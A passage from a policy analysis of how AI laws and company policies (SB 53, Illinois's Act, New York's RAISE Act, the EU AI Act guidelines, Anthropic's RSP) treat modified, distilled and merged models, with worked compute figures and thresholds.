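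Anthropic wrote in its announcement of version 3.0 that other companies had adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. In its May 2024 policy, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have had strong evidence for choosing four rather than six, or six months rather than three. The thresholds were guesses about how far a model could improve before an old assessment became unreliable.

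Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, replaced this approach with one built around published Risk Reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the reports cover both the risks of the company's models and its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy them. If a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, meaning how much the company's model adds to the danger already present, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that oversees Anthropic) must approve the report. An independent third party reviews the report if Anthropic considers it significantly redacted and the model is also "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar.

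The new approach may produce better explanations of risk, because a company has to justify its conclusions rather than only run tests on schedule. But it is harder to use as a test of modification. Under the old policy, an outsider who knew the dates and had a fair estimate of effective compute could work out when the company had to do an assessment. It is much harder for an outsider to tell whether a Risk Report has dealt adequately with a particular update.

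If Anthropic had put the fourfold and six-month triggers in its SB 53 framework, it would have had to follow them and to publish a justification within 30 days of dropping them. It put them in a voluntary policy instead, so neither requirement applied. A company therefore has more freedom to change commitments that it keeps out of its compliance framework.

### When somebody else modifies the model

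SB 53 requires a report on a substantially modified version of a model, but doesn't expressly mention modifications by outsiders. *More on SB 53*, a critical blog post written before the bill passed, asked whether the original developer would have to update its report when an unaffiliated company altered the model. The developer might not know about the change, and with an open model it might be unable to find out who made it. The post proposed adding a sentence to the bill stating that modifications by unaffiliated third parties create no new reporting duties for the original developer, but the enacted text contains no such sentence.

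The worry is reasonable, but SB 53 is most naturally read as requiring the report from the developer who deploys the model. A frontier developer must publish the report before or while "deploying" the new model or modified version, and the original developer hasn't deployed a version that an outsider modified and released. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) likewise reads SB 53 as placing no downstream liability on developers, in contrast to SB 1047.

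The original developer should still consider modification before it publishes the weights, because the Act defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify, and catastrophic risk to include foreseeable risks from deployment. A large developer's assessment of an open model should therefore cover the obvious modifications people will make, such as removing its refusals. A frontier developer must also report a critical safety incident involving "its frontier models" within 15 days, but the Act doesn't specify whether those include a copy that someone else has altered.

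It is less clear whether the outsider has to report. The blog post concluded that people who fine-tune someone else's model have no duties, because a frontier developer is a person who has *itself* used or intends to use enough compute. A reader disagreed in a comment, noting that the compute total includes the original training run and asking why that run shouldn't count for someone who fine-tunes the model.

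The two readings give very different results:

| Original training (FLOP) | Outsider adds | Total | Is the outsider a frontier developer if only its own compute counts? | If the original compute counts too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 10²¹ | About 2 × 10²⁶ | No | Yes |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | No | Yes |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 8 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | No | Yes |

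Under the reader's interpretation, a student who fine-tuned a large open model for an afternoon would be a frontier developer. The student would have to report critical safety incidents to the state and, if the change was substantial, publish a transparency report. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended this, since its findings refer to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The blog post's interpretation also gives some purpose to the words "the person has used, or intends to use", which would otherwise add little.

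But the post's interpretation leaves gaps, and the last row of the table shows the worst one. The model is the same as in the first example, except that one company trained the base and another did the reinforcement learning. The total compute is over 10²⁶ FLOP, so the result appears to be a frontier model. Under this interpretation, though, neither company is a frontier developer, because the first trained only a model below the threshold and the second used only 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP itself. Nobody has to report on the model. In the EU, the second company should expect to become the provider, because it used 37.5% as much compute as the original training.

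The post's interpretation seems the better one on the current wording. Under it, SB 53 counts compute one way to decide whether a model is covered and another way to decide whether anyone is responsible for it. The legislature could close this gap by making outsiders responsible once their own compute passes some level, but it would then need the kind of modification threshold it avoided in SB 53.

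### Illinois considers an answer

Illinois came close to addressing the question on 19 May 2026, when Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment to SB 315, a bill modelled on California's law. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the original developer would not be a frontier developer when an unaffiliated person created a modified or derivative version of its model. That person would be a frontier developer if they met the definition for that version.

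The allocation was sensible, but the drafting had problems. The first sentence wasn't limited to the modified version, so read literally, it could have freed a company from all its duties as a frontier developer once anybody modified its model, which happens to a popular open model within hours. The second sentence made the outsider responsible only if it met the definition, but didn't settle whether the compute of the original training run counted towards that.

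The Illinois General Assembly had dropped both sentences from its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* by the engrossed version, the text that passed the first chamber, and the final Act also omits them. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

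The Illinois Act's rules on modification are almost the same as SB 53's. It sets the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counts them cumulatively in the same way, and imposes the same duty to report on "a substantially modified version". Large developers must also describe how they decide what is substantial, as they must under SB 53. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that Illinois doesn't define the term either.

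Illinois's definition of a frontier developer, however, omits California's reference to what the person has used or intends to use. It covers a person who trains, or starts training, a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" of a frontier model. An outsider could still argue that it hadn't trained anything with that much compute, but the argument is weaker without California's wording because the specifications include the original training run. The same student might therefore be slightly more likely to count as a frontier developer in Illinois, although a court would have the same practical reasons to reject that result.

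Illinois also adds a check on how large developers apply their own criteria. From 2028 at the earliest, they must hire an independent auditor every year to review their compliance with the framework and reporting rules. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and its report must describe material deviations. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. An auditor could compare a year's releases with the company's stated criteria and ask why a particular update had no report. This would work well for a criterion like Anthropic's old fourfold rule, but much less well for a promise to consider whether a change is material.

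The Illinois Act requires large developers to have a framework only from 1 January 2028, but its duty to publish transparency reports has no delayed start. On its face, the Act therefore requires reports on substantially modified versions for a year before it requires large developers to explain what they mean by "substantially modified". California's law should fill most of that gap, since the same companies already have to publish their criteria there.

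Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly contains a more useful test. A developer would not have to publish a safety protocol and transparency report for a release if it did not reasonably foresee that the new model would differ materially, in capabilities or risks of critical harm, from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. "Material" would still need interpretation, but the developer would have to compare the new version with an identified earlier one. The test also covers modifications that change a model's risks using very little compute. But it depends on what the developer foresees before release, and developers have sometimes been surprised by what their models could do.

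## New York's distillation clause, enacted and then removed

California's SB 53 and the Illinois Act count the compute used to train and later modify a model, but neither mentions distillation, the training of a student model on a teacher's outputs. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, included a distillation clause when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. Under that clause, a student could count as a frontier model even if its own training took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that overhauled the law and removed the clause.

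### The clause as Hochul signed it

The signed text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), gave two ways for a model to become a frontier model:

1. A developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million.
2. A developer produced it by applying "knowledge distillation" to a model of the first kind, at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

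SB 1047 had a similar structure, but it covered fine-tuning where New York's law covered distillation. The signed RAISE Act had no rule for fine-tuning.

The law defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities". In supervised learning, the developer gives the model examples to imitate, such as questions with their answers. Because the definition included a larger model's output, it covered smaller models whose developers had never held the larger model's weights, whether or not the larger model's developer had agreed to this use.

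Companies distil both their own models and other companies'. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* notes that AI developers often use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their flagship models, such as o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. It adds that OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of using the technique to train a model from ChatGPT.

### What the definition left out

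The words "supervised learning" probably excluded reinforcement learning in which the teacher model only grades the student's attempts. The student would still learn from the teacher's grades, but it would have no examples to imitate. A developer could also have combined the two methods and argued about which one had produced the model.

The student also had to be smaller than the teacher, so a student as large as its teacher fell outside the definition, however closely it copied the teacher. The Act didn't specify how to measure size. The number of parameters is the obvious choice, but some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so a student could have more parameters than its teacher but use fewer per token. A company that distils a closed model usually doesn't know the teacher's size by either measure.

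The clause set no benchmark or margin for "similar or equivalent capabilities." Suppose a company trained a student model only on a frontier model's answers about virology. The student would be much worse than its teacher at most tasks, so the company could argue that their capabilities weren't similar, even though the student might have acquired the one ability that worried legislators. Read literally, the phrase also excluded a student that clearly surpassed its teacher, though a court might have treated similarity as a minimum to avoid that result.

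The clause also covered only one step of distillation. The teacher had to be a frontier model of the first kind, so a model distilled from a student was not a frontier model unless it qualified some other way. A company could have kept the small model it wanted to sell outside the clause by distilling a flagship into a medium-sized model and then distilling that into the small one.

The definition was very broad in one respect, because it set no minimum for how much of the training data had to come from the teacher model. Much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models, so a developer that trains on it is arguably using their output. Only the requirement of similar capabilities and the cost condition kept ordinary models out of the definition.

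### What $5 million buys

Suppose a developer has trained a teacher with a trillion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. Another company pre-trains a student with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. It has the teacher generate a trillion tokens of answers, picks the best tenth, and trains the student on them. With the same operations per token as in the earlier examples, and a price of $100 million for 10²⁶ operations, the figures are:

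| Step | FLOP | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | $240 million |
| Pre-training the student | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | $2.7 million |
| Generating a trillion tokens with the teacher | 2 × 10²⁴ | $2 million |
| Training the student on the best 100 billion | 1.8 × 10²² | $18,000 |

Everything except training the teacher cost about $4.7 million, so this student would not have been a frontier model in New York. The figure may have been much lower under the Act, because the New York State Senate text defined compute cost as the cost of compute "used in the final training run". If that means only the run on the teacher's answers, the compute cost was $18,000.

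The $5 million condition therefore excluded a large share of plausible distillation. A company training a 30-billion-parameter student would have needed about 28 trillion tokens to spend more than that on a single run. The Act also had no procedure for lowering the threshold as compute got cheaper, so more distillation would have fallen below it every year.

### Who would have had duties

Even a student model that met the definition of a frontier model created duties only if its developer was a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A newcomer that spent $20 million distilling a rival's best model would have made a frontier model but had no duties under the law. It would have become a large developer only with its sixth $20 million model.

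The clause therefore mattered mainly to companies that had already spent $100 million, which tend to be the ones that build the teacher models. It covered a company that distilled its own flagship model into a smaller one, if the work cost enough, but it did much less about a new company that distilled someone else's flagship, as OpenAI had alleged.

Before a large developer deployed a student that counted as a frontier model, it had to write and publish a safety and security protocol. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. It could not release a student that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Without the clause, none of these duties would have applied to a student below the main threshold.

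The clause also widened what a developer's protocol had to cover, which may have been its more useful effect. The protocol had to describe how the developer tested whether a frontier model could be "used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Because an expensive student model was itself a frontier model, the teacher model's developer had to consider dangerous distillation by others, including newcomers who had no duties of their own.

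A large developer also had to report "unauthorized use of a frontier model" within 72 hours if the use provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. If a rival sent millions of queries in breach of the terms of service, that would arguably have been unauthorized use. But the developer would have had to report it only if there was evidence of that increased risk, and the loss of a commercial advantage would not have been enough.

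### How the clause disappeared

In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill if the legislature promises to change it in a later bill, called a chapter amendment. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that Governor Hochul reportedly threatened a veto unless California's law, SB 53, replaced the bill's whole text, and then negotiated a compromise with the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores. According to City & State (2025), her opening proposal copied SB 53 almost word for word.

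Hochul gave her reason for wanting changes in the memo that accompanied her signature, objecting that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This objection could apply equally to the distillation clause or to several others. Another part of the memo, quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), lists agreed changes such as published frameworks, incident reports and a new state office, but doesn't mention distillation.

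Cooley and MultiState both report that the amendment removed the clause, but neither gives a reason. The change may not have been widely known at first. *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, by Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, still listed distilled models among those the law would cover. It relied on reports of the negotiations because the final amendments were not yet public.

The memo promises that when an unaffiliated third party has modified a frontier model, the original developer's incident report may describe the limits of what the developer knows. This suggests that Hochul expected original developers to report incidents involving altered copies, while SB 53 leaves open whether they must. The amended reporting rules do not include this allowance, although the new office could add it by regulation.

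The original Act, including its distillation clause, seems to have been formally in force for about a week. As signed, it was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives that date as 19 March 2026. Hochul signed the amendment eight days later, which moved the effective date to 1 January 2027. The original Act must have had little practical importance during that week, since the governor and legislature had already agreed to replace it.

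### What the amended Act covers

The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the old article and adopts California's definition of a frontier model. The threshold is still 10²⁶ operations, with no cost condition, and later fine-tuning and other material modifications count towards the total. The new definition therefore adds fine-tuning, which the old article did not mention, and drops the reference to distillation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the duties to publish frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's, so developers must also report on a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model.

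Nearly all distilled models fall outside the final law. MultiState concludes that the law doesn't cover distilled models, but a student model still counts if its own training takes more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer can also make a student by removing parts of the teacher and training the rest on the teacher's answers. Because that student starts from the teacher's weights, the compute used in the teacher's original training run should count towards its total.

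The Act refers to modifications that the developer "applies to a preceding foundation model", and ordinary distillation leaves the teacher unchanged. This weighs against treating all distillation as a "material modification" of the teacher, which would mean always counting the teacher's compute. That reading would also make the old clause redundant.

The amendment may also have narrowed the law through its definition of catastrophic risk. It defines this as a risk of harm from an incident "involving a frontier model" that does one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. On a literal reading, the definition doesn't cover a small student model that gives the same help. The original Act's definition of critical harm could have covered this case if the teacher was a frontier model released by a large developer. It included weapons whose creation a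 large developer had "materially enabled" by releasing a frontier model, though it also required the misuse to be reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

New York has kept an option that California lacks, because the new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the Act and may consider additional reporting requirements. The office probably can't classify small student models as frontier models, because the statute defines the term. But it might be able to require large frontier developers to report which distilled models they release, or whether they have detected others distilling their models. From 2028, the office's annual report may also recommend changes to the Act.

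### Why a student isn't a modified teacher

A test for modification compares an original model with a changed version of it, but distillation ordinarily leaves the teacher model unchanged. The student can have a different design, different parameters and a different developer, and may receive only text from the teacher. Under SB 1047, for example, such a student would not have been a derivative of its teacher, because it was neither a copy nor a modified version.

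The European Commission's guidelines deal with distillation mainly through their rules for counting compute. When a company works out whether a student model exceeds the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, it should count the compute used to generate its private training data, including discarded answers, as it would for reinforcement learning. But the Commission doesn't expect it to count the compute used to train the teacher model.

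For the student in the earlier example, the total is about 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the 10²⁵ threshold. Including the teacher's training would raise it to about 2.4 × 10²⁶, or 24 times the threshold. At the same selection rate, the company could have the teacher generate about 3.6 trillion tokens before the total without that training reached the threshold.

One reason to leave out the teacher's training is that a teacher may have hundreds of students, and it would be strange to count the same enormous run for each of them, including one that had seen only a few thousand of its answers. But without the teacher's training, the total barely reflects how good the teacher was. If a company replaced a mediocre teacher with the best model in the world, the student's training compute would not change, provided the two teachers had the same number of parameters and generated the same number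 of tokens.

The rule for generated data also has problems. The European Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. If somebody published the trillion tokens in the example, a company that trained on them could leave out 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 43% of the total. A company that uses a closed teacher model through an API has to guess the teacher's size. If it assumes 500 billion parameters instead of a trillion, it halves its estimate of the compute used to generate the data.

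The result is even stranger under the one-third test for outside modifiers, which applies if the company downloaded the student from another developer instead of pre-training it. The company has then modified the student's base model, not the teacher. The base took 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training it on the selected answers added 1.8 × 10²², or 0.7%. Including the compute spent generating the answers would raise the figure to 75%, but for a model without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only the weight updates, so 0.7% appears to be right. Under that indicator, the company has no provider duties for the distilled model, even if it learned a great deal from a frontier teacher.

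When a developer distils its own model, the lifecycle rule may apply instead, since distillation was one of the Commission's reasons for defining a model so broadly. The student could then be part of its teacher's lifecycle, and the developer's systemic-risk duties for the teacher would cover it too. But if the developer first gave the student a large pre-training run, the student seems to be a separate model, and the teacher's compute is not counted. A developer could thus have quite different duties for two small products with the same teacher and similar abilities.

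### Does a student start a new generation?

No law in force limits how much a model may gain over its predecessor, so none has had to decide whether a distilled student model should start a minimum interval or become a new baseline. The old New York clause would not have been a good starting point, because it served a different purpose. It grouped students with frontier models so that their developers would assess them. That is a sensible precaution even when the student is weaker than its teacher, since a student trained only on answers to mathematics problems, for instance, has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

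The case against treating a distilled model as a new generation is clearest when a company distills its own flagship. Under the 10-point cap and six-month interval used earlier, suppose the flagship scores 100 in January and a student distilled from it scores 97 in March, at a thirtieth of the running cost. If the student starts a new generation, the company can't sell it until July, and the flagship's real successor has to wait until the following January. The successor could also score no more than 107, because the baseline would have fallen to 97. These restrictions make no sense for a rule meant to slow the growth of the highest abilities, since the student has not raised them.

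The case is harder if a newcomer whose best model scores 70 distils a rival's flagship, which scores 97, into a student with the same score. The frontier has not moved, but the newcomer has gained 27 points in one step and can improve from there. If the purpose of the limit is to give governments time to prepare, it matters how many companies have reached the frontier and how careful they are. If the limit did not cover students, a company could skip years of permitted progress for a few million dollars.

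Whether a student model exceeds the cap therefore depends on the baseline. The newcomer's student exceeds it by 17 points if each developer has to measure gains against its own last model, but neither student exceeds it if everyone measures against the best model already on the market. The common baseline better fits the aim of slowing the frontier, and it doesn't penalize companies for catching up. However, it does nothing to slow the spread of dangerous abilities. That would need a separate rule, such as limits on who may train on a frontier model's outputs.

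How urgent that is depends on how much of the teacher's ability passes to students in practice. Companies sell distilled versions of their flagships, which suggests the students keep enough ability to be useful, but these products may sell well because they are fast and cheap. Even if OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek is true, it would not establish how much of DeepSeek's performance came from ChatGPT. The Commission's decision to exclude the teacher's compute isn't evidence either way, because it is a rule for counting operations.

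A student may be able to surpass its teacher, though the case for exempting students also assumes that it can't. A teacher that solves a certain kind of problem in 20% of attempts has about an 89% chance of solving each one at least once in ten independent attempts. When a program can check the answers, the developer can train the student only on correct solutions. The student may not learn to solve every such problem, but the method doesn't limit it to a 20% success rate. A developer can also take the best answers from several teachers, or give the student further reinforcement learning after distillation.

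A student can even be weaker than its teacher on each attempt but solve more problems for the same money. The 30-billion-parameter student in the earlier example can make 33 attempts for the cost of one by its trillion-parameter teacher, if the answers are equally long. If each attempt has only a 10% chance of solving a problem, the student's chance of solving it at least once in 33 attempts is about 97%, compared with the teacher's 20% in one attempt. These figures assume that attempts are independent and that there is a reliable way to recognise a correct answer, which many tasks don't have. Where these assumptions roughly hold, a test that allows each model one attempt would rank the student below its teacher, while a test that gives each model the same budget would rank it far above.

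It would therefore be better to measure a student like any other model, both per attempt and at a fixed cost, and to start a new generation only if it clearly exceeds the common baseline. A student that merely matched its teacher could then go on sale as soon as it had its own risk assessment. Exempting all students automatically would be a mistake, and so would treating every student as the start of a new generation.

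Distillation would cause a different problem for a waiting period like Amodei's, which would restrict research use only for models with significantly greater capabilities. During the wait, the company could distil the restricted model into a student whose capabilities fell just short of that threshold, and use the student for research immediately. Distillation is arguably already a forbidden use, since it uses the restricted model to train another, but a drafter who wanted to be sure would have to prohibit training on the restricted model's outputs until the wait was over.

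## Merged models and whose training compute counts

A merged model is made by combining its parents' weights, whereas a distilled model is trained on its teacher's answers. Merging takes almost no training, so the compute a law attributes to a merged model depends almost entirely on how the law counts the parents' training.

### How merging works

Suppose one weight is 0.40 in a base model, 0.46 in a copy fine-tuned for programming and 0.38 in a copy fine-tuned for translation. A simple average of the two copies makes it 0.42 in the merged model. The developer can also favour one copy, for instance by mixing them 70 to 30.

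Another method adds up the changes that fine-tuning made. *ACLArena* (2026), a paper on training models in several stages, gives the general formula:

θ(merged) = θ₀ + λ₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ₀) + …

Here θ₀ stands for the weights of the base model, and θ₁ and θ₂ for those of the fine-tuned copies. Each λ sets how strongly to apply one copy's changes. If both λs are 1, the weight in the example becomes 0.40 + 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.44. If both are 0.5, the result is the plain average again. A developer can raise a copy's λ if the merged model turns out weak at the skill that copy was fine-tuned for.

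Small changes to these numbers can affect performance unevenly, so some developers use a program to search for good values. In an evolutionary search, the program makes many merged candidates, tests them, and varies the best to make the next batch. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) lists a version that runs on consumer-grade graphics chips.

Nearly all these methods require parents with the same design and starting weights, as *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) points out. Starting weights matter because the order of a network's internal units is arbitrary, and shuffling the units along with their connections doesn't change the network's answers. Two training runs that start from different random weights therefore tend to put similar abilities in different places, and averaging their weights mixes unrelated numbers. Fine-tuned copies of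 one base start with the same arrangement and largely keep it, which *Model Merging* (2026) gives as part of the reason they combine much more easily.

### What merging has achieved

Developers used to fine-tune a model several times with different settings, keep the copy that scored best and discard the rest. *Model soups* (2022), one of the founding papers on model merging, showed that averaging the weights of several copies often produced a better model that took no more compute to run. Companies now use the technique routinely.

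*Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere's report on its 111-billion-parameter model, describes a much more ambitious use of merging. Separate teams started from a common model and trained expert models in programming, mathematics, safety and other skills. Cohere then averaged the experts' parameters, choosing the proportions by trial and error. The merged model scored on average only 1.8% below the experts. A few scores improved, while programming scores fell the most.

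A short round of extra fine-tuning brought many scores up to the experts' level or beyond. After further training, the final model solved 26.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, compared with 23.4% for the programming expert. But it remained worse than the expert at translating COBOL, an old business language, into Python.

Developers also merge copies of a model saved at different points in a single training run. The released base version of A.X K2, for example, is a weighted average of the last six copies saved during pre-training, which were about 1.6 billion tokens apart, and it was stronger than any of the six (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026).

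Merging doesn't always work this well, even when the models share a base. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) tested merges of models fine-tuned for different language pairs. Merging models that translated into the same language produced a model that beat the base model but not the individual fine-tuned models. Performance fell sharply when the models translated into different languages.

DeepSeek chose distillation for its V4 models, partly to avoid such losses. It trained more than ten specialist models and used them all as teachers for a single student (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The advantage over merging may be modest, since *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which merging recovered most of the gains from this kind of distillation. A developer may therefore be able to use either method, and the two have quite different legal effects in the EU.

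### The European counting rule

Under the annex to the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer creates a model by combining existing weights, the compute used to train those weights counts towards the cumulative total for the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Suppose a company merges two independently trained models that took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. Both are below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, so it is presumed to pose a systemic risk under the AI Act. The merge may have taken only a few minutes on one computer. Independently trained models rarely merge well, so the result could easily be worse than either parent. To rebut the presumption, the company would still have to persuade the Commission that the merged model lacked the abilities of the most advanced models.

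The proportions don't affect the total, which would still be 1.2 × 10²⁵ if the company mixed the parents 99 to 1. Weighting each parent's compute by its share would defeat the rule. The shares add up to one, so the total could never exceed the compute of the largest parent, however many strong models the company combined.

In a searched merge, most of the work is testing candidates. The Commission excludes purely diagnostic evaluations, but these tests determine the model's final weights, so they should probably count under its general rule that providers include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Including them will seldom change the outcome, since testing normally takes far less compute than pre-training.

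The contrast with distillation matters more, because the compute used to train a teacher doesn't count. DeepSeek pre-trained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion tokens, with 49 billion parameters active on each token. A rough estimate of the compute is

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is just below the threshold. The uncertainty in this estimate is larger than the gap, so it can't show which side of the threshold the model is really on. But if it is right, and if training ten specialists took another 10²³ FLOP each, merging them would have produced a total of about 1.07 × 10²⁵. With distillation, the specialists' training drops out, and the model stays below the threshold as long as the rest of its later training took less than 3 × 10²³.

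### When the parents share a base

The merging total for DeepSeek counts the shared pre-training run once, though the Commission doesn't expressly say this is correct. Suppose someone merges two fine-tuned copies of a base model that took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and fine-tuning each copy took another 5 × 10²³. Adding the copies' cumulative totals of 6.5 × 10²⁴ each gives 1.3 × 10²⁵, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. Counting the base model's training only once gives 7 × 10²⁴, which is below it.

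In general, if *n* copies share a base that took *B*, and fine-tuning them took *F* altogether, the total is either *nB* + *F* or *B* + *F*. The difference can be very large:

| Merge | Adding the parents' totals (FLOP) | Counting each training run once (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent models of 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Two fine-tuned copies of one 6 × 10²⁴ base | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 7 × 10²⁴ |
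| Six late copies from one run of 6 × 10²⁴ | About 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁴ |

The last row is the best argument for counting each training run only once. The developer of A.X K2 averaged six copies of the model saved late in a single run. This took no more training than releasing the last copy would have, so it would be absurd to attribute six times as much compute to the merged model.

The algebra of merging also suggests counting the base model's compute only once. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a report on small models for finance and the Thai language, rewrites a weighted average of fine-tuned models as the base plus a weighted sum of the changes from fine-tuning, so the base appears only once. A formula for weights isn't a rule for counting compute, but it shows that a second copy of the base contributes nothing new.

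Adding the totals has the practical advantage of requiring no knowledge of the parents' history. Someone who merges two downloaded models may not know whether they share a base. But a merge that works well is evidence that they do, and anyone with both sets of weights can check how closely they match.

Counting each run once also works when models are merged in several stages. Cohere merged one set of experts, used the result as the starting point for another set, and merged those too. Adding the models' totals at every stage would count the early training many times. If the Commission counts each run once, someone merging copies like those in the example would need nine to pass 10²⁵, since eight would only equal it.

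### Whose compute modifies the model?

The one-third test for outside modifiers depends on the compute "used for the modification". Suppose a company downloads one of the two independent models and merges the other into it. On a narrow reading, the modification used only the compute for the merge, which is almost none. On a broad reading, it also used the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP spent training the other model, which is 100% of the original model's training compute.

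The narrow reading fits the wording better. The Commission describes modification as typically involving training on additional data. Its rule for merged weights appears only in its account of cumulative compute, a measure it doesn't use for models without systemic risk. The broad reading would also require the company to summarise training data it had never seen.

But the broad reading better reflects what changed the model. Without it, the merged model in the example is in the systemic-risk class, but nobody counts as its new provider under the indicator. The developers of the two parent models have duties for their own models, and they could hardly have foreseen every model somebody might merge with theirs.

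The broad reading has much less effect if the parents share a base. A company that merges one of the fine-tuned copies above into the other counts as adding 5 × 10²³ FLOP to a model that took 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, an increase of about 8%. The merge would pass the one-third threshold only if the base's training compute were counted again as part of the modification.

The broad reading also requires deciding which parent is the original. If training one parent took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training the other took 10²⁴, the modification is 17% of the original when the larger parent is the original and 600% when the smaller one is. The company would naturally choose the larger parent. The choice would have mattered less under SB 1047, which treated copies combined with other software as derivatives, because a merge of two covered models might have counted as a derivative of both.

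The Commission should probably keep the narrow reading of the indicator and rely on its underlying standard of significant change when a merge matters. The indicator would then almost never apply to merging, but it would also spare the many people who average public models as a hobby.

### Should a merge start a new generation?

Under a proposed per-generation limit, the case for exempting merges is strongest when the parents are already public.

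Suppose one released model scores 100 on programming and 70 on biology, another scores 70 and 100, and their merge scores 98 on both. The average has risen from 85 to 98, which exceeds a 10-point cap. But anyone could already get a score of 100 in either subject by choosing the right model, and a simple program could send each question to the better one. The merge mainly saves memory and the effort of using two models, so it shouldn't start a new generation. As with distilled students, the regulator should compare the merge with the best released models, but on each ability separately instead of on an average.

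This argument fails if the parent models were never released. A large developer typically merges expert models that exist only inside the company, as Cohere did, so the merge is just a late step in preparing an update. The regulator should then measure the whole gain over the models already on the market, including the gain from training the experts.

The answer should also change if the merged model clearly surpasses its parents. Averaging has produced such gains, though most reported gains are small. They may be larger on tasks that need several skills at once. For example, a cyberattack might require both finding a flaw in a program and persuading an employee to open a file. An attacker can alternate between two specialist models, but one model with both skills may do better. Separate tests of programming and persuasion would miss this improvement, so the regulator would need tests that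 combine them.

Like fine-tuning, merging can weaken a model's refusals without making it more capable. That is a good reason to reassess the risks, but not to impose a six-month wait or set a new baseline.

Compute can't distinguish these cases, because merging uses so little of it. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research service, discusses two ways to assess how much a modification has changed a model's behaviour. One is to compare the abilities or individual answers of the two versions. The other is to use indirect measures, such as the compute and data that went into the change. For merges, only the direct comparison would be of much use.

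Comparing models directly takes far more work than merging them. Cohere found that evaluation was the bottleneck, and used about 500 separate measures to guide its final model. A company that already tests its merges this thoroughly could give the results to a regulator with little extra work. Because a hobbyist could not, a per-generation limit should require such tests only when a merge might plausibly exceed the best models already released.

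## How older product laws decide when a changed product is new

Laws on product safety, air pollution and medical devices all have tests for when a change to an existing product or facility brings new duties, and some of these tests are decades old. For example, a factory might fit a faster motor to a press, or a utility might rebuild an old power station one part at a time.

### The Blue Guide's three conditions

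Before a manufacturer sells a machine or a toy in the EU, it must check the product against the legal safety requirements, a step called conformity assessment. The European Commission's Blue Guide explains when a changed product needs a new one. As CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, sets out, a change makes a product new if it meets three conditions:

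1. It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee.
2. It changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.
3. Somebody then supplies the product again or, under some laws, puts it into service.

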